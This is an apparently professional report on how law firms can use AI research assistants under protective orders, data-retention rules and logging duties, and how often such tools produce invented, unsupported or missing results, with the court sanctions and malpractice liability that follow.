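The plaintiffs reasonably objected that the order still lets them post a nonconfidential document on a public website, and asked why putting it into a chatbot would do more harm. Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell answered that open AI tools make information available on a new scale and that nobody can effectively take it back. Neither point is strong, since anyone can copy a web page, and a model that trained on a document once will often fail to reproduce it. Her better reason was that parties who expect their files to end up in public tools will produce less and redact more. She also relied on case-specific facts, including the security of a chemical plant and European privacy law, and the plaintiffs gave no estimate of what the restriction would cost them. A judge in an ordinary contract dispute like Alder's might limit the clause to confidential documents.

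The third case, *Airbnb v. Tillman*, comes from the same Kansas court. Since December 31, 2025, the court's standard protective order has included an optional AI paragraph. It requires anyone submitting confidential material to an AI tool to ensure that the environment is secure, that unauthorized people have no access, and that the material is deleted at the end of the case. Airbnb and Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark suit, agreed on a stricter version that required anyone who "intends to submit" such material to first certify each safeguard to the other side in writing.

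Tillman, who had certified nothing, kept Airbnb's files on his own hard drive and let Codex, an OpenAI agent that works on a user's computer, open the folder while it helped him with the case. He told Airbnb's lawyers that he hadn't uploaded anything. On December 2, 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the program access to the files counted as submitting them (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Her reading matches how such agents work, since the model runs on the provider's computers and the agent has to send it the text it reads, wherever the original file is stored.

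Tillman lost because he had not provided the certificate, not because he lacked a paid service. He said his account had been at OpenAI's Business level or higher throughout the federal case. He couldn't have given an honest certificate anyway, because he told Airbnb that he could erase his own folder and saved outputs but "cannot independently certify" what happened in the provider's retention and backup systems.

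Wieland permanently barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move it where his AI tools could not access it, and awarded Airbnb the expense of briefing its sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had drafted with it. Either side can still object to the district judge.

A law firm could make Tillman's mistake without anyone deciding to use AI on the documents. iManage's assistant, for example, now searches a firm's whole document platform. If Alder's lawyers save the supplier's production there, the assistant could have access to it before anyone sends a notice or signs a certificate. The firm should block the assistant's access to new productions until someone has read the protective order.

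### An index of the supplier's documents

None of the three judges was ruling on a law firm's index, but their terms would apply to one.

| Case | Before indexing | While the case lasts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Morgan v. V2X* | Check that the provider's contract bars training and most disclosure to third parties, and includes a right to delete | Keep confidential documents out of any tool without those terms | Use the right to delete |
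| *Jeffries v. Harcros* | Notify the other parties of the tool and allow objections | Use only closed tools for everything produced; no training, except of a tool used only in this case | Delete all produced material from the tool |
| *Airbnb v. Tillman* | Certify in writing that the tool can delete everything, is secure and admits no unauthorized person | Treat the assistant's access to a folder as submission | Carry out the deletion that the certificate promised |

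The simplest way to comply with all three is to keep a separate index for each case. If the supplier's 50,000 documents make 1.5 million passages in their own index, Alder's lawyers can delete them all in one step. In a firm-wide index, the firm would have to find each passage by its label and would miss any that were mislabeled. A separate index also keeps Birch's lawyer from getting an answer based on the supplier's price list, which the protective order probably lets Alder's lawyers use only in this lawsuit.

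Even after the firm deletes the index, the supplier's text may survive in logs, saved summaries, cached answers and embeddings that the database hasn't yet erased. The firm needs to list these places when the case begins, because people are unlikely to remember them years later.

The provider's backups present the problem that Tillman described, and even a large firm can't inspect them. A lawyer can honestly certify what the contract says, for example that the provider must erase deleted data from its backups within a stated number of days. If the order demands more than that, she should ask the party that produced the documents to accept the contractual promise, or ask the judge to change the clause, before she indexes anything. Tillman asked for new wording only after he had given Codex access to the files.

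### What providers keep

OpenAI's 30-day limit on abuse-monitoring logs applies to business customers. Consumer chats normally stay in a user's account until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then usually erases them within 30 days. Providers can keep flagged material much longer. Anthropic's terms in 2025, for example, let it keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its systems flagged them as violating its usage policy. Zero data retention prevents most of this storage.

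A court order overrides all these periods, even when it comes from a lawsuit to which the customer is not a party. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted chats in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and they argued that evidence disappeared whenever users deleted their conversations. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

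OpenAI said the order covered its consumer accounts, its Team plan for smaller businesses, and customers who connected their own software to its models without zero data retention. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention.

The duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue saving chats from accounts the publishers had flagged. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats, with identifying details removed.

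Suppose Alder's case had ended that summer, and the protective order required the lawyers to delete the supplier's documents by July 31. If they had used an ordinary business connection to OpenAI's models, they could have deleted every copy they held while OpenAI went on storing answers that quoted the supplier's files. A judge would be unlikely to punish them for copies that another court had ordered OpenAI to keep. But a certificate saying that all copies were gone would have been false, and the lawyers might not have known it.

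Zero data retention would have prevented this, because OpenAI would have had no log to preserve. It is the best contract term a firm can get for complying with a deletion clause, but it can also leave nobody with a record of what the assistant did.

### The Justice Department's memorandum

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence," the federal government's term for AI under a September executive order. Robinson (2026) points out in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools.

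In the memorandum, Attorney General Todd Blanche tells prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed and decided, what warnings they had, and what the system did. He gives zero data retention as an example of a choice they should check is reasonable given the risks of the use. He also tells them to ask whether the company kept other evidence, whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

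The DOJ memorandum does not ban zero data retention. It "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). But a company with no records risks prosecutors thinking less of its compliance program when they decide whether to bring charges.

A law firm has a better reason than most companies to choose zero data retention, because it owes its clients confidentiality. Much of what its assistant does is also privileged or work product, and under long-standing department policy, prosecutors should not ask companies to waive those protections. The memorandum matters more to clients than to law firms. Robinson gives the example of an agent that reprices a supplier contract, emails the other company and books the order overnight. If Alder's purchasing department ran such an agent and its lawyers recommended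 the zero-retention settings they use themselves, Alder might have no way to show an investigator what the agent had done. Before giving that advice, the lawyers should ask what records Alder keeps itself.

### The expert whose prompts were missing

Lawyers need their own records of how expert witnesses use AI. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert, the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, testified that she had used AI "as a sieve" to find the relevant documents among those Shell had produced. According to Dechert, she and a computational scientist used OpenAI's GPT-4o through a private Microsoft server. When Shell wanted to see the prompts, it learned that the foundation's team had not stored the experimental ones.

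In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to disclose every prompt Oreskes or her team used to produce her report. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal decision of its kind. Spencer Fane explains that Farrish treated the prompts as part of the expert's method, like a formula or computer code. The two sides had agreed to protect the experts' notes and drafts, but he did not think that agreement covered prompts.

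District Judge Vernon Oliver paused the order while he reviewed it. According to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*, the foundation argued that it was being told to hand over material that didn't exist. In November Oliver upheld the order in full, as Minerva26 reports, and gave the foundation until December 18 to comply.

Oliver also gave a reason that could cause experts more trouble than Farrish's. It held that the prompts used to choose the documents an expert reviewed are part of the basis for her opinions. Rule 26 requires her report to include that basis whether or not anyone asks, whereas an opponent has to ask about her method. Under Rule 37(c)(1), a party that omits required information can lose the right to use it at trial, unless the omission was justified or harmless. An expert with no record of her prompts might therefore lose part of her testimony.

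It seems fair to require an expert to record the prompt that the software applies to every document, even though nobody would expect her to write down every instruction she gave a student sorting boxes of paper. The prompt determines which documents she never sees, and the opponent can check it by running it again. The prompt alone may not be enough for that check, because a different version of the model could choose different documents.

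The ruling matters for retrieval because every search selects some documents and leaves out others. If Alder's expert asks the firm's assistant for emails about late deliveries, the ten passages she gets depend on her wording, the contents of the index and the embedding model. A useful record would include all three, along with the passages returned. She should also have her own workspace, since an opponent can obtain her questions much more easily than the lawyers'.

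### Keeping the record at the firm

The judges who wrote deletion clauses were mainly worried about an opponent's documents remaining with companies the parties don't control. People who need a record mostly don't care who holds it. A firm can therefore largely meet both demands if the provider stores nothing and the firm keeps its own log.

Under this arrangement, the firm has to run its own index or find another company to host it under a suitable contract, because OpenAI's zero data retention doesn't cover the indexes it hosts. If the firm's log fails, the provider has no copy. The log is also one of the firm's most sensitive records, since it shows what every lawyer was worried about and when. Both intruders and opposing parties would want it. Work-product protection should cover much of it, but the firm might have to argue for that protection entry by entry, as the party in *Fontainebleau*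 had to.

Sorting the log by matter makes deletion and preservation easier. Each entry would carry the matter number, the user, the time, the question, the documents retrieved, the model version and the answer. The firm could then delete the supplier's material without touching anything else, or preserve Alder's entries while Birch's expire on schedule. Lawyers would have to choose a matter before asking a question, and some would choose whichever one was already open. A permission filter limits the damage from those mistakes, but it can't correct the matter number in the log.

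**Recording references instead of text** reduces the conflict with protective orders. For each passage, the log would store the document's number and a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. If Alder's lawyers ask 600 questions and get ten passages each time, the log lists at most 6,000 of the supplier's 1.5 million passages and contains none of their wording. After deleting the documents, the firm can still show which ones the assistant retrieved. If the supplier produces one again, the firm can use the hash to confirm that the text is the same.

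The firm would no longer be able to reread the text the model was given. If Alder later complained that the assistant had misquoted a delivery schedule, the log would identify the schedule but not show its text. The assistant's answers often quote the documents, so they would also need separate treatment. The firm could delete them with the index, or move the important ones into the case file if the protective order lets lawyers keep their own work product, as many orders do. Moving them would also remove them from the AI tool, where the Kansas clause required deletion.

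Fixed deletion dates keep the log from growing forever, but deleting entries too early defeats the log's purpose. European lawmakers set a six-month minimum for keeping logs of high-risk AI systems, a category that probably doesn't include a private firm's research assistant. According to *When the agent becomes a witness* (Robinson, 2026), they have postponed that requirement until at least December 2027.

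In the Connecticut case, Oreskes's team ran its AI review from March to July 2025, and Shell sent its requests that September. A log kept for 30 days would have been empty by then, while one kept for six months would have held nearly everything. But the lawsuit had been going on since 2021, so nobody had any reason to wait for a request before preserving the log. For work on a pending case, the better rule is to keep the log until the case and any appeals end.

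**Litigation holds** override those dates. When someone at the firm expects a lawsuit or investigation, they stop the scheduled deletion for the matters involved. Under Rule 37(e), a judge can act against a party that failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic information it should have kept, but only if the lost information can't be restored or replaced. A complete log at the firm could replace whatever the provider deleted. A hold works only if somebody remembers to issue it and the software stops deleting, so the firm should test it on an invented matter, as it would test an ethical wall.

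A hold can also conflict with a protective order. Suppose Alder's case against the supplier settles, and the order gives Alder's lawyers 60 days to delete the supplier's documents. On day 40, they learn that federal prosecutors are investigating the prices the two companies agreed on. Deleting the index may destroy evidence, but keeping it past day 60 would violate the order. The lawyers should tell the supplier and ask the judge who issued the order for permission to keep the material under seal, where the assistant can't access it, until the investigation ends.

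## Wrong or missing results: how often they occur and who is liable

A good log records which passages the assistant retrieved, but not whether they were the right ones. Suppose Alder's supply contract gives it 60 days to report defective parts, and a later amendment cut that to 30. When Alder's lawyer asks for the deadline, the assistant finds the contract, misses the amendment and answers "60 days," with a link to the clause. She sends notice of the defects on day 45, and Alder loses a claim worth $3 million.

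The assistant invented nothing, and its link leads to the clause as quoted. Courts and newspapers have paid most attention to invented cases, which are the easiest error to catch.

### Five kinds of error

**Invented sources** became notorious in 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. Retrieval should make invented sources rarer, because the model has real documents to work from. But *CoCoLex* (Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing guarantees the model will stick to the passages it receives.

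**A real source that doesn't support the claim** will pass a check that only confirms the source exists, so someone has to read it. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) counts this error in 933 of the 2,203 matters (about 42 percent) in a public database of AI errors in court.

**Outdated law** looks right even to someone who reads the cited case, because the case does say what the assistant reports. Lawyers check for it with a citator, a service that flags decisions that later courts have overturned or weakened. The New Jersey public defenders decided against searching all case law partly because about 7.8 percent of lower-court decisions are later reversed, according to Stammbach and colleagues. A firm's own files also go out of date, and citators don't cover internal memos.

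**A missing document**, like Alder's amendment, leaves nothing to check. Every citation in the answer can be perfect.

An assistant can retrieve **a correct passage from the wrong matter**. If Alder had an earlier dispute with another supplier, its lawyer might ask for the settlement ceiling and get the figure from the old memo. An ethical wall wouldn't prevent this, because she is allowed to open both files.

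| Error | Does a check that the source exists catch it? | What does catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Yes | A citation database |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | No | Reading the source |
| Outdated law | No | A citator for cases; for internal files, a date and someone who knows the subject |
| Missing document | No | A separate search, or a person who knows the file |
| Passage from the wrong matter | No | The matter's name beside the passage |

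*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should ask whether a source supports a claim in the relevant court, on the relevant date and at the relevant stage of the case. This is a better test than whether the source exists, but it covers only the claims an answer makes, so evaluators also have to check for omissions.

### What the tests have found

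In *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study of three commercial research tools, Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions, the figure lawyers quote most often. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source didn't support it. They published their test plan in advance, so they couldn't choose the questions or the scoring after seeing the results. In the 2024 version of the study, Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42 percent.

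At error rates of 17 to 33 percent, 1,000 answers contain 170 to 330 errors, and a reviewer who catches 90 percent of them leaves 17 to 33. More errors remain if some are omissions, which are harder to catch. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 200 errors, 50 of which are missing documents. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of the other 150 errors but none of the omissions leaves 65 errors, compared with 20 if the reviewer had caught 90 percent of all 200.

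LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls the Stanford study outdated and criticizes people who still use it against vendors in 2026. The vendors have since released new assistants, CoCounsel and Protégé, which the study didn't test. LexisNexis disputed the results at the time, telling Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate.

A test by New Jersey's public defenders is closer to how a law firm would use an assistant, because it used their own briefs. Experienced defenders gave NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents, a small set of relevant briefs and asked it 100 questions. Stammbach and colleagues report problems in 66 percent of the answers. Some answers invented citations or pointed to the wrong source, some missed a legal nuance, and others were incomplete, wordy or off topic. This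 count is broader than Stanford's because it includes faults such as wordiness that don't make an answer wrong. NotebookLM has also changed since the test. Because of problems like those in the test, the office's own search tool doesn't answer questions.

The same project directly measured how much relevant text search models miss. The researchers took 170 of the defenders' real questions and marked 543 relevant paragraphs in public briefs and directives. The best of eight off-the-shelf search models put only 37 percent of the relevant paragraphs in its first five results. A model that writes an answer from five such passages would lack most of the relevant text.

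*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) tested eight systems on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The study split each answer into separate claims and checked each one. Depending on the system, between 8 and 48 percent of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support. Long answers are part of the reason. In the data protection test, GPT-5 combined with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5 percent of those claims were contradicted or unsupported, but 20 percent of the answers contained at least one such claim.

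The search method mattered as much as the model. Replacing keyword search with embeddings raised GPT-5's share of flawed answers on data protection law from 20 to 36 percent but lowered GPT-4's from 31 to 20 percent. A firm therefore can't assume that a result for one combination of model and search method applies to another. The lowest figure, 8 percent, also looks unreliable. It counts both contradicted and unsupported claims, so it should be at least as high as the figure for contradicted claims alone, which the paper gives as 17 percent for the same system.

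In an experiment from October 2026, Demir tested what models do when the right source is missing. The experiment used 5,314 excerpts from American opinions in which a court cites a case and describes what that case decided. Demir hid each description and offered the models several candidates, including "none of these." In 1,670 excerpts, none of the candidates was right, but six general-purpose models still picked one in 38 to 86 percent of these. The lowest rate was 30 percent, for a model that returns probabilities and writes no text, but it also rejected every candidate in 26 percent of the excerpts where the right one was present. Most of the models were small and cheap, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so the best current models might do better.

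In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with practicing lawyers on 200 questions. The lawyers scored 71 percent for accuracy and the four products between 79 and 81 percent, according to Xira. The products still aren't safe to use unchecked, because a score of 80 percent leaves many flawed answers. But a firm that bans AI and goes back to manual research shouldn't expect fewer errors.

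Newer systems make subtler mistakes. Hicks describes a test by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

### Errors that a judge sees

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions involving AI-invented material listed 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026. By Vaquill's count in October, about two-thirds came from the United States. Most involve people without lawyers, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

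The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models, and doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem overall. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more cases. The quarterly figures leave about 944 cases from before 2026, but Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted only 712 at the end of December 2025, so he must have added more than 200 older ones later. The models also didn't improve steadily. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT on the same 92 drafting tasks. The best model from 2024 fabricated 1.2 percent of its citations, while GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.6 percent.

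Charlotin's database can include only errors that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about, so it would leave out an amendment that an assistant missed and nobody noticed.

*Johnson v. Dunn* gives the fullest account of how a judge divides blame between a firm and its lawyers. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in Alabama, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prisons. In May 2025, Dunn's lawyers at the firm Butler Snow filed a motion for permission to question Johnson under oath. That motion and another cited cases that don't exist. One of the lawyers, Matthew Reeves, had taken the citations from ChatGPT, and nobody checked them. Reeves and two colleagues, William Cranford and William Lunsford, admitted this after Judge Anna Manasco ordered them to explain, according to Midpage's *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025).

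On July 23, Manasco disqualified all three from the case. She also publicly reprimanded them, referred them to the Alabama State Bar, and ordered them to give her decision to their clients, their opponents and the judges in all their pending cases (ABA Journal, *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers off case*). Every lawyer at Butler Snow was to receive a copy. She did not fine them, reasoning that there wouldn't be so many similar cases if fines and embarrassment worked (quoted in Legal AI Governance). She released two other lawyers whose names were on the filings.

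Manasco did not sanction the firm because, in her words, it had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct." It had adopted an AI policy in June 2023 that required written approval and independent verification, and it had repeatedly warned its lawyers. Leben adds that the firm required verification even for output from CoCounsel, its approved legal assistant. After the discovery, the firm investigated its other filings and found no wider problem. According to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025), Manasco also cited the firm's warnings and policies when she explained why a fine and a reprimand weren't enough for the lawyers.

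Other firms may not get the same result as Butler Snow. Under Civil Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Except in exceptional circumstances, the rule makes the firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations. But the request to question Johnson was a discovery motion, and Rule 11 doesn't apply to those. Judges instead rely on other powers, including their inherent power to punish misconduct, which usually requires bad faith or something close to it. If the false citations had been in a brief on the merits, Butler Snow would have had to argue that its precautions amounted to exceptional circumstances.

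Courts have sometimes sanctioned a lawyer for false citations or quotations without sanctioning the firm. In November 2025, an Alabama judge reprimanded a former Gordon Rees lawyer over false citations, while the firm avoided sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025). Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his own firm's AI subcommittee. When he learned that quotations in his brief didn't exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

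In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), the lawyer used CoCounsel, an AI assistant built for legal work, and still filed a brief with errors. Steven Howe, whom the court had appointed to appeal a client's sentence, had a staff member upload the trial court's documents to CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results." The brief cited real cases, but three of its quotations were not genuine. It also said that one decision had reversed the kind of longer sentence the client was fighting, when that decision had upheld it.

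The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and started a process that could lead to discipline. It noted his candor and his 40-year career without discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. Judges have treated concealment much more harshly. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, decided by the same court shortly before *Farris*, two lawyers defied an order to explain their false citations. They had to pay their opponents' fees, double costs and $15,000 each, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog.

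Bar discipline is separate from any action a judge takes. The duty of competence covers careless research, and the duty of candor requires a lawyer to correct a false statement of law made to a court. Demir reports that California's bar has proposed writing a duty to verify citations into its candor rule. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and are accurate.

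### Errors that only the client sees

No judge would sanction Alder's lawyer for the missed amendment, because she cited nothing false to a court. Alder would sue her for malpractice, and would have to prove that she owed it a duty, that she fell below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer, that her mistake caused a loss, and how large the loss was. To prove causation, Alder would have to show that it would have won the defect claim if the notice had gone out on time.

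Claims over invented citations often fail this last test, since a judge who catches the citations may still decide the case the same way. Alder has a much stronger claim over the missed amendment. A competent lawyer would probably have checked the contract file for amendments before advising on a deadline, and the loss follows directly from the late notice.

An employer is ordinarily liable for its employees' negligence at work, however carefully it trained them, so the firm's AI policy would not protect it from a negligence claim. Butler Snow's policy protected that firm because the judge was considering sanctions, which depend on whether the firm itself behaved badly.

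Malpractice insurance should cover Alder's claim, because a standard policy covers negligent legal services whatever tools the lawyer used. It typically doesn't cover sanctions, fines or returned fees, so the lawyers in *Whiting* probably had to pay the $15,000 themselves. Some insurers have begun to write AI exclusions into business policies. Malpractice policies usually cover claims made while they are in force, whenever the error happened, so an AI exclusion added at next year's renewal could remove cover for this year's mistake. A firm should therefore read the renewal terms and answer the insurer's questions about AI accurately, since a false answer could give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim.

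### What the provider will pay for

The firm could try to recover its loss from the provider of the assistant, but the contract will usually prevent this. Business contracts for AI software commonly supply the service "as is," make the customer responsible for checking the output, exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and cap the provider's total liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. If the firm pays $150,000 a year, the cap would limit recovery to 5 percent of Alder's $3 million. The provider would also argue that the whole loss is indirect, so it owes nothing. Providers often promise to defend customers against copyright claims over the output, but that promise doesn't cover wrong answers.

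Lawyers can rarely shift the loss in the same way. Under Model Rule 1.8(h), a lawyer can't limit malpractice liability to a client in advance unless the client has its own lawyer for that agreement. A large company like Alder might have in-house lawyers who could agree to a limit, but they have little reason to, so the loss usually stays with the firm and its insurer.

There is a reasonable case for providers bearing almost none of the cost of errors. The provider charges a similar fee whether a question is worth $300 or $3 million, and doesn't know which it is. The lawyer knows, and can check the file. But only the provider can see errors across all its customers and fix the search, and it has less reason to look for errors when it bears so little of their cost.

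A firm that can't raise the liability cap can ask for promises about things the provider controls, such as reporting known faults within a set number of days, giving notice before changing the model or search method, and sharing its test results. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes one such test, in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is a vice president at Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel, so a firm should still run its own test.

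### Whether legal tools need less checking

ABA Formal Opinion 512 says that a tool designed for legal practice "may require less independent verification or review," particularly where the lawyer's experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. In its example, a lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts may not have to read every contract if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

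The argument for this view is partly practical. If lawyers had to redo all the work, the tool would save nothing, and clients would pay for both the tool and the repeated work. Lawyers already rely on sampling in document review, where nobody reads every page the software excludes. Work done without the tool isn't perfect either, as the Vals comparison showed.

A tool designed for lawyers may have better sources or a citator, but its design is weak evidence that it is accurate. Magesh and colleagues found high error rates in tools built specifically for lawyers, and in the Vals test ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products. In *Farris*, the judges wrote that lawyers need to know how a tool can go wrong even when it comes from a trusted legal technology company. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues more broadly that no body of evidence supports the duties lawyers have when they rely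 on AI. Studies appear slowly, each covers a particular tool and task, and the tools change in the meantime.

Experience with a tool is a better reason to check less, but only if the lawyer has been checking its answers. If she has accepted 500 answers without opening a source, she knows only that nobody complained. If she compares 60 summaries with their contracts and finds no errors, she can be about 95 percent confident that the tool errs on fewer than 5 percent of similar contracts. Across 1,000 contracts, that could still mean almost 50 bad summaries. That might be acceptable for a first sort by expiry date, but not if one wrong summary could cause a merger to fail.

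The State Bar of California's *COPRAC Advisory Regarding Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hallucinations* (2026) is stricter, telling lawyers to "independently verify any AI-assisted work product before relying on it in any context." Read literally, that would forbid the ABA's contract example. The two are consistent if testing a sample counts as verification, which seems sensible for large sets of documents. Sampling is not enough for a court filing, because a brief contains perhaps 30 citations, which a lawyer can read in full, and *Farris* requires her to verify every one.

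### Making errors easier to catch

**Links to the source passage** help with several of the five errors if they open the exact passage and show the matter, the date and whether the document is a draft. If the matter's name appeared beside the old settlement ceiling, Alder's lawyer would see that the ceiling came from another dispute. A link alone proves little about whether an answer is correct. When LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations," it told Legal Dive that the phrase meant a user can follow a hyperlink to the reference.

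Software can also compare every quotation with its source word for word, which would have caught all three false quotations in *Farris*. Santosh and colleagues change how the model writes. For each word, their method combines the model's own prediction with the words of the retrieved passages, and favors copying when the model's prediction is uncertain. In tests on five legal datasets, this kept answers closer to their sources, but it can't help when the retrieved passage is the wrong one.

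Checking whether a case supports a claim is harder to automate. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from old appellate briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to find them. It caught 83 percent of misstated holdings but only 53 percent of wrong page references. Judging from its overall scores, roughly six in ten warnings were false alarms, and the share would be higher in an ordinary brief, which has fewer errors. A lawyer can use such a checker to decide where to look first, but she still has to read the citations it doesn't flag.

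**A visible "nothing found" message** means the model doesn't have to pick the closest wrong source. Demir found that the most cautious model also rejected many right answers. For legal research this is usually acceptable, because an unnecessary "nothing found" only means another search, while a wrong source can end up in a brief. Demir also halved the wrong citations by accepting an answer only when two different models agreed. The message should state what the assistant searched, for example that it covered the contract folder but not email. It should also be worded the same way whether a file is restricted or missing.

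**Tests for missed documents** need questions whose answers the firm already knows. Lawyers could write 100 questions about closed matters and list the 300 documents that answer them. If the assistant retrieves 210 of those documents, it misses 30 percent. The questions should have undisputed answers, such as which document sets a notice period, because people disagree about which documents are relevant. In the New Jersey project, an independent reviewer agreed only moderately with the researchers' judgments. The test should include amendments, scanned letters and files that use unusual names for things, and the firm should repeat it whenever the provider changes the model or the search.

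A test like this would probably have revealed Alder's problem. The firm can fix it by labeling each amendment with the contract it changes, so that the assistant can retrieve both whenever it finds one.

Lawyers have reason to check an assistant's answers more carefully when a mistake would cost more. If the assistant gets deadlines wrong 2 percent of the time, and a wrong deadline would forfeit a $3 million claim, relying on an unchecked answer carries an expected loss of $60,000. An hour spent reading the contract file to check it costs a few hundred dollars. At the same error rate, mistakes in a list of possible deposition topics would cost almost nothing.

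| Use of the answer | Sensible check |
|---|---|
| Ideas or a first look at a subject | Read it critically |
| Summaries of a large set of documents | Test a sample first, and again after any change to the tool |
| A date, an amount or advice the client will act on | Open the source, then search separately for amendments and later versions |
| A court filing | Read every cited authority, compare every quotation and run a citator |

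The assistant can support these checks by showing the lawyer what an answer might lack. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats invented content as unavoidable and focuses on showing reviewers a summary's omissions and unsupported claims. A firm could also block a lawyer from exporting a draft until she has opened each source. That would at least create a record, but she might open a case without reading it, and Howe spent six hours on the *Farris* brief without removing any of its three false quotations.

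## Lawyers' professional responsibility as a model for holding deployers accountable

When Alder loses its $3 million claim because an AI assistant missed an amendment, it can sue the law firm, which took on the work and had a duty to do it competently. Alder doesn't have to find out whether the fault lay in the language model, the search software or the way somebody filed the document. People harmed by AI in other settings often have no one so obvious to hold responsible.

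Suppose Alder's purchasing department uses an AI agent to decide which suppliers to drop. The agent confuses two companies' delivery records and drops a small maker of brake valves that has never delivered late. Nobody in the department holds a professional license that could be revoked or owes the valve maker a professional duty. Some parts of the system that holds lawyers accountable would still work for Alder, but others depend on a licensed profession.

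### What the model consists of

**A named person answers for the work.** In California, at least one attorney must sign every court filing in her own name, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). Alder could copy this by naming a manager who answers for the purchasing agent. Similarly, the chief executives and chief financial officers of public companies must personally certify the financial reports, though neither officer needs a professional license.

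A license does make a difference, though, because the lawyer had to qualify for it and can lose her living if she loses it. It also gives her a reason to refuse an order, since Model Rule 5.2 requires a lawyer to follow the ethics rules even when her boss tells her not to. By contrast, if Alder's purchasing manager objects to switching on an untested agent, he mostly just risks his job.

**Lawyers cannot pass their responsibility to an AI tool.** Under California's Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. Before the bill passed, Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) asked what "delegate" means. Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026) reports that the law firm Holland & Knight reads the provision as allowing AI to help with research, drafting and document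 review while attorneys stay responsible for the legal judgment. On that reading, an assistant may find the deadline in Alder's contract, but it shouldn't decide by itself whether Alder gives notice of the defects. The draft Florida opinion on AI agents is more specific. According to Robert, it says agents should never take depositions or negotiate claims.

Alder can accept responsibility for what its agent does without a license. But lawyers have a long-standing idea of which work only they may do, and purchasing departments don't. For other fields, legislators have to decide which judgments a person must make.

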